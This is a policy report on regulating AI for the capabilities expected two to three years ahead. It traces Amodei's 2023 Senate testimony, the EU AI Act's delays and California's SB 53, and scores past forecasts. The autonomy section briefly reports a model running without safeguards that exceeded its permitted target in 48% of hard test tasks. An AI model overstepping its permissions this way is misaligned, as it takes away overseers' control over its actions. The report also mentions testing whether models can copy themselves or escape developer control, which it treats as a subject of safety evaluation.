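# Regulating AI for the capabilities expected in two to three years

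## What is the argument, and who made it?

The two-to-three-year argument is that governments should design AI rules for the systems they expect in two to three years, rather than those already on sale, because more capable systems are likely to exist by the time the rules take effect. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops and sells the Claude AI models, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that policy should "skate to where the puck is going", a maxim from the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Amodei spoke as an expert on the technology, but he also had money at stake, because any resulting law would bind Anthropic and its competitors.

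### The steps of the argument

1. AI systems are improving very fast.
2. The improvement follows from a few measurable inputs, so people can extrapolate it some years ahead.
3. A law takes years to pass and take effect.
4. Policy should therefore aim at the technology of two to three years later, which may differ radically from today's.

Amodei does not mention in his written testimony that passing and enforcing laws takes time, but his conclusion depends on it. If Congress could pass and enforce a new law within a month, it could wait and regulate capabilities once they appeared. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published the same month by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, adds the missing premise that building a regulatory regime takes a long time and AI advances quickly.

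A rule's lead time is the time between the decision to make it and the date it first binds anyone. If a law has a lead time of two years and then goes unamended for four, it will govern the systems that exist two to six years after the decision to make it. On that timeline, two to three years is, if anything, a short horizon.

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. To support the claim about measurable inputs, Amodei roughly measured a trained model's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of each chip and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grew by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubled about every year. At the low end that gives 2 × 1.4 × 2, or nearly sixfold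 growth a year, and at the high end 5 × 2 × 2, or twentyfold. Over two years the product grows by a factor of 32 to 400, and over three years by a factor of about 180 to 8,000.

Even at the low figure, a law written for current systems would be far out of date by the time it took effect. But the range is very wide (after three years its two ends differ by a factor of more than 40), and it covers only inputs, so a legislator can't use it to calculate when a model will be able to help someone make a virus. Amodei relied mostly on experience to link inputs to abilities. He had helped document the smooth trend at OpenAI in 2018 and had watched it continue since. Two years before the hearing, he wrote, people thought it was absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke, but by 2023 chatbots often did.

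Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They accepted that overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computation and data, but argued that specific abilities can still appear suddenly. They added that users keep finding new abilities after release by retraining a model on special data, wording requests differently or connecting it to other software. Their case for early rules depends heavily on being unable to predict where AI is going, whereas Amodei's depends on being able to. A good forecast would let a legislature write rules for a particular danger, but a poor one is a reason to cover every model that might turn out to be dangerous.

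Someone can take the problem seriously without being alarmed by current AI. *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expressed little regulatory concern about existing language models, but said that later systems might bring qualitatively different capabilities and risks, and called this a "policy planning problem".

### Three classes of risk

Amodei sorted the dangers of AI by when they would arise. The short-term risks, which were already present or soon would be, were invasions of privacy, copyright disputes, bias, factual errors and misinformation. The medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all through biology. The long-term risks would come from systems that act with growing autonomy, and at the extreme might threaten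 humanity. He admitted that some concerns, such as the effect on jobs, did not fit neatly into any of these groups.

Amodei asked the senators to look first at the medium term because, he told them, it had an "alarming combination of imminence and severity" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024, the official record of the hearing). His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. The researchers examined whether AI systems could supply the specialist knowledge that certain steps in making a biological weapon require, and that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this and saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, systems two to three years later would fill in all of them.

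That is an inference from partial to complete success. He described the study publicly only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing on the rest, so outsiders could not check it at the time. The forecast is easier to check because the window he named closed in July 2026.

He thought long-term risks were too abstract and distant for direct policy. He wrote that it might be best to approach them through nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". A government that has learned to test models for help with weapons has laboratories, staff and legal powers that it can use for other tests, including whether a system can copy itself or escape its developer's control. At the hearing he called testing a scaffolding for many different concerns. He also told the senators that truly autonomous systems might arrive not much later than the biological danger, which would leave little time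 to practise.

Others rejected the choice to prioritize the middle class. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that fear of future harms can distract from what governments could do about present ones.

### What Amodei asked Congress to do

Amodei made three recommendations.

1. Secure the supply chain, from the machines that make chips, through the chips, to the trained models on company servers. Developers such as Anthropic should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, because a thief who copies a trained model gets its abilities without paying to train it.
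2. Make safety testing mandatory. New models should have to pass tests at regular points during training and again before release, with threats to national security at the top of the list.
3. Fund the science of measurement, chiefly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, and a proposed public computing resource for researchers.

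He meant these measures to work together. Control of the supply chain would protect the American lead, which would give Congress room to impose strict standards at home. Better measurement would give the tests some meaning. He said at the hearing that without it, the regulatory apparatus would be a rubber stamp. He accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

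Little in the list depends on an exact forecast, because a test measures what a model can do once it exists, whatever anyone predicted. The forecast affects when to start building the testing regime and which tests to prepare first. Amodei expected the tests to fail sometimes. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that regulators would need a way to recall models that had wrongly passed, and that the process should have "some living element" so that it could incorporate new knowledge about which tests are good or bad. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and saw some chance that they would be needed by 2024. In June 2026 he wrote that government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

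### Frontier models, thresholds and kinds of rule

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about biology. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models more narrowly, as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They stressed "could" because many of the duties they proposed have to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

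Lawmakers need some way to pick out such models, and the most common is to count the arithmetic operations used to train them. One such operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOPs a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^26. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A capability threshold instead applies the duty when tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, such as finding serious software flaws unaided. A developer can estimate computation before training begins, but can test abilities only once there is a model to test.

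Both ideas are now in force. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

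The kind of rule matters as much as its content, because some kinds are much quicker to make and change than others. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and usually only the legislature can amend it. A government agency makes rules under powers that a statute gives it, and it can revise them without a new vote on the statute. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can make in days but can also break. In the week before the hearing, seven AI companies made eight commitments at the White House, including some on safety testing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

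SB 53 contains all three. The major developers were already publishing their own safety frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislators found the practice too uneven to rely on, according to the AGORA text. The statute made such frameworks compulsory for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A state agency may adopt regulations that let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Another state body must review the definition of "frontier model" every year, but it can only recommend a change. By contrast, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself through a delegated act, a rule made under powers the statute grants.

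### Three neighbouring proposals

Amodei wanted AI development to continue, so his two-to-three-year argument was not a proposal to ban the technology before it arrived. Under his scheme, companies could sell a model that passed its tests. He thought the benefits to medicine, energy and education could be profound, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best defences against powerful AI would often require powerful AI.

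Technology-neutral law instead sets a duty or forbids a result whatever tools people use, so a caller who imitates a relative's voice to commit fraud breaks the same law whether or not software does the imitation. Russell, who testified beside Amodei, proposed something close to this to the Senate Judiciary Committee: regulators should pull from the market any AI system that breaks a set rule, for instance by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Regulators can write such a rule without forecasting which models will exist, but a recall comes only after a violation. For biological weapons, Amodei wanted tests that would stop a dangerous model before release. One law can combine technology-neutral duties with technology-specific rules. The European Commission describes the AI Act as setting result-oriented duties and leaving technical solutions to industry standards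 and codes of practice, but the Act also has a numerical compute threshold.

Planning for the distant future concerns machines that might exceed human abilities altogether, at a date nobody can give with confidence. Amodei took that prospect seriously but did not ask Congress to legislate for it directly. A horizon of two to three years is short enough for forecasters to extrapolate from existing models and soon find out if they were wrong.

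### What the metaphor demands

Carter Price and Jack Riley of RAND, an American policy research organisation, used the same hockey maxim in a January 2024 commentary and explained what a government would need to follow it. A skater has to know the puck's direction and speed, plan a route to it, and have the skill to follow that route. Similarly, a government needs information about the speed and direction of AI progress, tools for comparing possible responses, and officials who understand AI well enough to use both. President Biden's executive order on AI, then in force, required developers of potentially dangerous models to report on their training and testing. Price and Riley pointed out that these reports would be of little use unless the government employed analysts who could turn them into risk assessments.

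Price and Riley also recommended scepticism towards claims that human-level AI was imminent, together with close monitoring. People had described fully self-driving cars as months away for nearly a decade, and drivers who relied too much on the existing technology had crashed and died. For planning, Price and Riley favoured robust decision-making, a family of methods for finding policies that perform well across many plausible futures. This advice is hard to reconcile with the maxim, because a skater commits to one spot on the ice. A legislature that did the same could produce an overfitted rule, one shaped so closely to a single predicted future that it works badly in others.

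### Facts and judgements

Three of the steps are empirical. Anyone can check how fast AI has improved and count the months between a bill and the first duty it imposes. The third step, the claim that people can extrapolate progress, is harder to test because chips and algorithms might improve as Amodei projected while the abilities that worried him arrived early, late or in another form. A fair test has to compare dated predictions about abilities with what later models could do.

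The conclusion that policy should aim two to three years ahead also rests on a judgement about whether it is worse for a rule to come too late or to turn out wrong. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the tension between acting early enough to prevent the largest harms and waiting to learn what those harms are, and favoured starting at once. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took the opposite side. It argued that legislators who try to "future proof" the law in haste will probably get the details wrong, that their errors will outlast the technology they had in mind, and that AI laws should therefore be limited in duration. How often this has happened is a factual question, and the history of earlier technologies can help answer it.

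A person can also accept all the factual premises and still doubt that Congress should write detailed rules in advance. Bengio shared Amodei's sense of urgency, but told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody yet knew what the regulations should be in one, two or three years. He asked for an agency agile enough to write them when the time came.

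## Why do rules written for current AI fall behind?

Rules for AI fall behind because legislators take years to finish them, while developers release stronger models every few months. Amodei's argument for regulating the capabilities expected in two to three years depends on that delay, but he did not measure it. The European Union's AI Act is now old enough that its delays can be measured. They complicate his argument because the longest postponement came mostly from unfinished technical standards and missing national authorities, which a better forecast of AI would not have fixed.

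### The pacing problem

Technology tends to change faster than law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up, and credits the idea to Moses (2007) and Marchant and colleagues (2011). "Structural" means that even competent, well-informed legislators would fall behind, because they have to consult the people a law will affect, build a majority and give companies time to comply, while a developer can release a model without doing any of this.

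Rules can fall behind because an old rule no longer fits the technology, because a new activity has no rule, or because officials are slow to notice changes. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI that controls robots, treats slowness to notice as a separate "observational" lag, which researchers could measure by how late reports reach the authorities. It also describes an institutional lag, the time authorities take to respond, and a distributive lag, the time needed to adjust policy to who gains and who loses. The argument is mostly about the future, since the paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence yet of such robots in use.

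### How long a rule takes to bind anyone

Lead time starts with the decision to make a rule, so it doesn't include the time officials take to notice a problem. Officials then draft a text, and a legislature passes it. Engineers may then have to write technical standards, and the duties begin on dates set in the law. The AI Act shows how long each of these stages took in practice.

| Stage of the EU AI Act | Dates | Duration |
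|---|---|---|
| Drafting: white paper to formal proposal | February 2020 to April 2021 | 14 months |
| Passing: proposal to entry into force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months |
| Standards: formal request to first published standard | May 2023 to July 2026 | 38 months |
| Application: entry into force to the first bans | August 2024 to February 2025 | 6 months |
| Application: entry into force to duties on general-purpose models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 months |
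| Application: entry into force to high-risk duties, stand-alone systems | August 2024 to December 2027 | 40 months |
| Application: entry into force to high-risk duties, AI inside products | August 2024 to August 2028 | 48 months |

The stages overlap, because the European Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act was finished. The first bans began to apply 45 months after the proposal, and the last high-risk duties will begin to apply 87 months after it.

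Other legislatures have been faster. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it bound developers from January 2026. Developers didn't have to wait for standards because each writes its own safety framework. But SB 53 followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California needed almost two years. Two years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of how long a statute takes when the process goes fairly well.

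### Which years a law governs

A law that takes two years to take effect and then stays unchanged for three governs the models that exist two to five years after work on it begins. A forecast two to three years ahead covers only the first of those three years. Amodei's horizon would fit exactly if the legislature took two years to act and then revised the law every year. Few statutes are revised that often, so his horizon is close to the minimum lawmakers need.

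Amodei's growth rates give a wide range, from about six to twenty times a year. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites narrower estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that the computation used in training has grown four to five times a year since 2010 and that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, for a combined growth of 12 to 15 times a year. Its estimate for computation falls within the 2.8 to 10 times a year implied by Amodei's figures for chips and chip speed, but its estimate for algorithms is higher than his.

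| Years after the decision | Amodei, low | Amodei, high | Epoch AI, low | Epoch AI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the law first applies) | 32 | 400 | 144 | 225 |
| 3 | 180 | 8,000 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| 5 (legislators replace the law) | 5,800 | 3.2 million | 250,000 | 760,000 |

*Growth in training inputs, as a multiple of the level when legislators decided to act, if each rate holds.*

These numbers measure what goes into a model. The Centre for Future Generations misleadingly calls the product an "effective capability gain", but a model trained with 200 times the inputs isn't 200 times as good at anything in particular, or 200 times as dangerous. Counting doublings gives a better sense of scale. On Amodei's figures, the inputs double between 2.5 and 4.3 times a year. They would have doubled 5 to 9 times between the drafting of the law in this example and the time it starts to apply, and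 12 to 22 times by the time it stops applying.

Test scores are more direct evidence of how quickly AI improves. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that come without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

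A bill drafted in March on the assumption that AI could not work out an unfamiliar game would have been wrong within eight months. The quickest amendment to the AI Act so far also took eight months from proposal to entry into force. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a tested ability can improve within a single legislative session, though it doesn't measure anything dangerous and few legislators would write a law around it. The gap between Astra's two scores also matters for regulators, because a rule that depends on a test result depends partly on the software that the testers put around the model.

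### How the AI Act met ChatGPT

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI mainly by its use. It banned a few practices and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Most other software carried light duties or none. This works well enough for a program that only ranks job applicants, but badly for a model that can also write software and give medical advice, because its developer can't know what each customer will use it for.

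OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. National governments had already begun drafting clauses on general-purpose AI, but negotiators settled the current duties during 2023 and reached a political deal that December. They gave general-purpose models their own chapter, which sets documentation duties for all such models and further safety duties for the most powerful, identified by a compute threshold. A Code of Practice later filled in the details. An expert surveyed in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) recalled that the original high-risk logic "couldn't handle general-purpose AI models well", and thought the separate treatment gave the law some hope of lasting.

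Legislators wrote the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models largely in reaction to ChatGPT, but by the time the duties applied in August 2025, they covered models built up to 32 months after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until August 2026. Even this timing was close to a best case, because legislators were already working on a bill when ChatGPT arrived and could add to it. If ChatGPT had come out in late 2024, just after the Act entered into force, they would have needed a new proposal.

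The episode supports Amodei's horizon, but it also supports people who distrust early legislation, because the 2021 text was an early law and still missed the most important AI product of the next two years. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, but also warns that it may be premature and lock institutions into a course that AI does not follow.

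### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties had a different problem. The Act states them broadly, requiring providers to manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. Harmonised standards turn such duties into technical specifications. Following them is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to meet the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee to develop them in June 2021. The formal request came in May 2023, which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, described as well in advance of the Act's adoption.

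The standards meant to show companies how to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties were first due in April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported that the work would probably run into 2026. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials in September 2025, scheduled the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. On that plan, companies would receive the standards at about the time the duties began, or later.

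The committee had too much work and needed agreement from too many people. Its members came from more than 20 countries and included companies, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs. Many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, also pointed to the standards bodies' limited resources and to legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts.

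The first finished standard covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force from 14 October, ten weeks after the high-risk duties were originally due to apply. The cybersecurity standard was further behind. According to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months late, with publication expected in January 2027.

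By then the European Union had changed the dates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools. Legislators split the AI part from a wider package to move the August deadline in time, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). They set fixed dates instead of tying the start to standards. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit, got 16 more months, until December 2027. High-risk AI inside products got one more year, until August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

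The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments left the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. The chapter that legislators added late, for the newest technology, has applied since 2025, while the part they planned from the start will not apply until at least six and a half years after the proposal.

### Technology, standards and politics

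Most of the postponement had little to do with the speed of AI, so not all of it should count as evidence for the pacing problem. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the new dates to late standards and guidance and to the slow establishment of national authorities. It does not argue that hiring or credit software had changed so much that the duties no longer made sense. Even if the Commission had known in 2021 exactly what AI would look like in 2026, it would still have needed a quality-management standard and an authority in each country.

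Politics also contributed. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the amendment's final adoption in June 2026, describes the amendment as part of a wider campaign to cut administrative burdens and make Europe more competitive. EU leaders had asked for that campaign after reports by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The amendment's content fits this account. Late standards can explain why legislators moved the dates, but not why they also softened the duty on companies to make sure that staff understand AI, or extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. Ojanen and colleagues described the proposal as a deregulatory response to geopolitical competition, which seems right for these two changes but too strong for the new dates.

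Part of the amendment did respond to changes in technology. Legislators banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, citing the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption. The ban applied from December 2026, about four months after the amendment entered into force.

In the United States the delay has been almost purely political. More than three years after Amodei testified, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that several members of Congress were calling for urgent action on AI, but most were about to leave Washington until after the November 2026 elections. The party leaders in the House disagreed about whether regulation was Congress's job. Speaker Mike Johnson told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted immediate legislation. According to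 News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026), the only measure that could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

Different causes of delay need different remedies. Forecasting helps when technology causes the delay, because drafters can leave room for expected changes, but it doesn't help an understaffed standards committee, which needs money and an earlier start. Every month of delay, whatever its cause, means drafters must forecast further ahead. The high-risk duties will first apply more than six years after they were proposed, so even a three-year forecast would have been too short.

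### What European experts expected

Ojanen and colleagues asked European specialists in mid-2024 what would keep AI regulation useful as the technology changed. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in repeated rounds meant to bring out disagreement over policy as well as agreement. Of the 203 people they invited, 29 responded, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and NGOs. In the first round, 18 of 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up.

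In the second round, the researchers listed features that might make the AI Act future-proof and asked how important each was. Resources for enforcement came first, with 15 of 18 respondents rating them somewhat or very important. Updating the law through secondary rules came next with 14. A technology-neutral definition of AI, which lawmakers often treat as the main way to keep a law from becoming outdated, got 11. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last with nine.

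A panel of eighteen is too small to settle the matter, and only one respondent in that round worked in industry. The panel also answered before any of the Act's duties applied. But later events support their view. Two years on, legislators cited unready national authorities as a reason for delaying the Act's high-risk duties, and nobody blamed the definition of AI. Most of the panel (80%) also disagreed that the EU should keep relying on self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice.

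Ojanen and colleagues connect this to research on European telecoms law by the legal scholar Ibáñez Colomo, who argued that whether a law lasts depends more on legislators' continued commitment to it than on clever drafting. This complicates the case for regulating two to three years ahead, because it suggests that a government with a fixed budget might get more from spending on inspectors and engineers than on better predictions about future models.

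### Does general law need an update at all?

One Delphi respondent disputed that the pacing problem applies generally. This expert argued that law sets out what a society values, and that new technologies have to fit it. On this view, the law of negligence, fraud and consumer protection already covers AI. A general duty binds the maker of a new product from the first day. Another respondent noted that courts can also read an old statute in light of its purpose.

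An old law can reach a new AI product quickly. Italy's data-protection authority used the EU's 2016 general privacy law to block ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Ojanen and colleagues nevertheless point to European inaction over ChatGPT's breaches of privacy and copyright law, so a law that applies quickly can still change little.

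In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into AI developers. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency was relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which Congress gave it in 1938.

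A law that predates the electronic computer was enough to compel frontier developers to hand over safety records while Congress was still debating whether to legislate. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models, which is more pressure than many AI-specific laws exert.

But the power has limits that matter for the dangers Amodei described. The FTC can accuse a company of deception if it promises safeguards that it doesn't have. If the company openly admits that its model is risky, the FTC has to show that releasing the model is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The agency doesn't have to wait for a disaster, but it would have to prove its case model by model, with no agreed test of what counts as too dangerous. It also has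 no general power to make a developer pass a test before release. The inquiry came only after safety incidents had occurred, as would the recalls that Russell proposed to the Senate.

A specific rule can add to existing law, as Europe's ban on nudification systems does. Legislators acknowledged in the European Union's amending regulation that making such images could already break other laws, including criminal law, but much of that law applies to the person who makes the image. The new ban also applies to the company that sells the system, if it built the system for that purpose or if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Legislators tied adequacy to the state of the art, so the requirements can rise as safeguards improve, without another amendment.

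## How well can AI capabilities be forecast two to three years ahead?

Legislators who spend two years on a law are implicitly forecasting AI progress, because even a law written for today's AI assumes that AI will stay much the same. The record since 2022 suggests that people can forecast the general pace of progress a few years ahead, though they have usually underestimated it. They have been less reliable at predicting which danger would come first, and hardly anyone has a tested record of forecasting the resulting harm.

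### Four different forecasts

A regulator might want to know how capable the best models will be overall, whether and when they will gain a particular dangerous ability, and how much harm people will do with it.

General capability is the easiest of these to forecast because it is an average. Epoch AI, for example, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If developers make less progress than expected in one skill and more in another, the errors partly cancel. The overall score also tends to follow the computation and research effort that companies put in, much of which they plan years ahead.

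Forecasts of a particular ability don't benefit from this averaging. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. Someone who had correctly predicted the best model overall, and assumed it would also be best at software engineering, would have been wrong about that skill.

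Dates are even harder to forecast, because a small error in the growth rate compounds every year. Harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether anyone wants to carry out an attack, whether the developer's safeguards work and how fast defenders repair their systems.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for general capability on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, a forecast that AI will be "twice as capable by 2028" has no definite meaning. Legislators can still use forecasts about something concrete, such as a model's score on a named test or whether it will be able to finish a given task.

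### Scoring the 2023 testimony

Amodei's window of two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026. His forecasts are hard to score because he gave no probabilities and wrote that most things "may" or "could" happen, which can't strictly be wrong. A more useful test is whether senators who believed him would have prepared for the right things.

| Subject | Forecast in July 2023 | Position by July 2026 | Score |
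|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Possible "extraordinary insights" across many disciplines | Large gains in mathematics and coding, thinner evidence elsewhere | Right direction, too broad |
| Cyber | Possible misuse on a grand scale | A model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software | Right about the ability and its date |
| Biology | Substantial risk that AI could supply every missing step towards a weapon, without safeguards | Developers could not rule out serious help, but nobody had shown the full ability in public | Unproven |
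| Autonomy | A long-term risk, with no date | Agents finishing many hours' worth of software work alone | Sooner than the label implied |

Amodei's science forecast looks most accurate in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best AI score on it rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That September, two months after Amodei's window closed, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Missing by two months is very good for a three-year forecast. But Amodei had predicted a revolution across "broad swaths of many" disciplines, and mathematics is unusual because researchers don't have to wait for experiments.

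He wanted developers to test for four risks by June 2026: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also named nuclear technology and chemistry as areas of possible large-scale misuse, but neither is among those four.

Biology was his main concern, and it is the hardest part to score. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The tests did not establish that it would. In a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily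 explain. The trial tested the models of mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones, but it shows that a model can do well on written biology tests and still give beginners little help in the laboratory.

Nobody has publicly attributed a large-scale biological attack to AI. In June 2026, a month before his forecast window closed, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, so he still placed the danger in the future. But he had forecast what would happen without safeguards, and Anthropic and other developers had added some. This part of the forecast is close to untestable because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

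Amodei's forecast for autonomy was, if anything, too slow. His written testimony described most AI systems as passive and listed autonomy among the long-term risks. By September 2026, researchers at OpenAI were using coding agents (AI systems that write and run software by themselves) throughout the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that these agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that in tests with very hard or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target it had permission to work on 48% of the time, while the newer Astra model never did. Systems that act alone and sometimes exceed their permissions therefore already exist, but the catastrophic loss of control that Amodei placed among the long-term risks has not occurred.

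### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, 33 months after the hearing, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

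Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and created the potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. The Trump administration issued an executive order on AI the same month. Anthropic had made the forecast, built the model and run most of the tests, and it benefits commercially when customers believe its models are unusually powerful, so its account needs outside support, and some exists. When METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured an early version of the model in May, it had to warn that its tasks were no longer hard enough to measure that level of ability reliably. By September OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, which suggests that the ability was not limited to one company.

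The episode confirms Amodei's forecast about the ability and when it would arrive, but not about misuse "on a grand scale", because the developer held back the model and used it to help defenders.

It also shows that a forecaster can be right about the general danger and wrong about the order. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei devoted a whole section to biology and said little about cyber misuse beyond a suspicion that something similar "may be possible", but the cyber danger came first. A law limited to biology would not have covered Mythos, while the broader testing regime he asked for, which included cyber, would have. If Congress had started on such a law in July 2023 and taken two years, the tests would have been in force nine months before Mythos. If it had waited for Mythos and taken just as long, they would begin in April 2028.

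### What other forecasters expected

A single forecaster can be lucky, so it helps to look at groups. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 forecasters (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Roughly half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Over several stages, they tried to change one another's minds.

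One of their questions is a good test because it covered a period of about three years. It was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's later scoring. AI systems did it in July 2025. One result can't show that a probability of 8.6% was wrong, but the same groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests.

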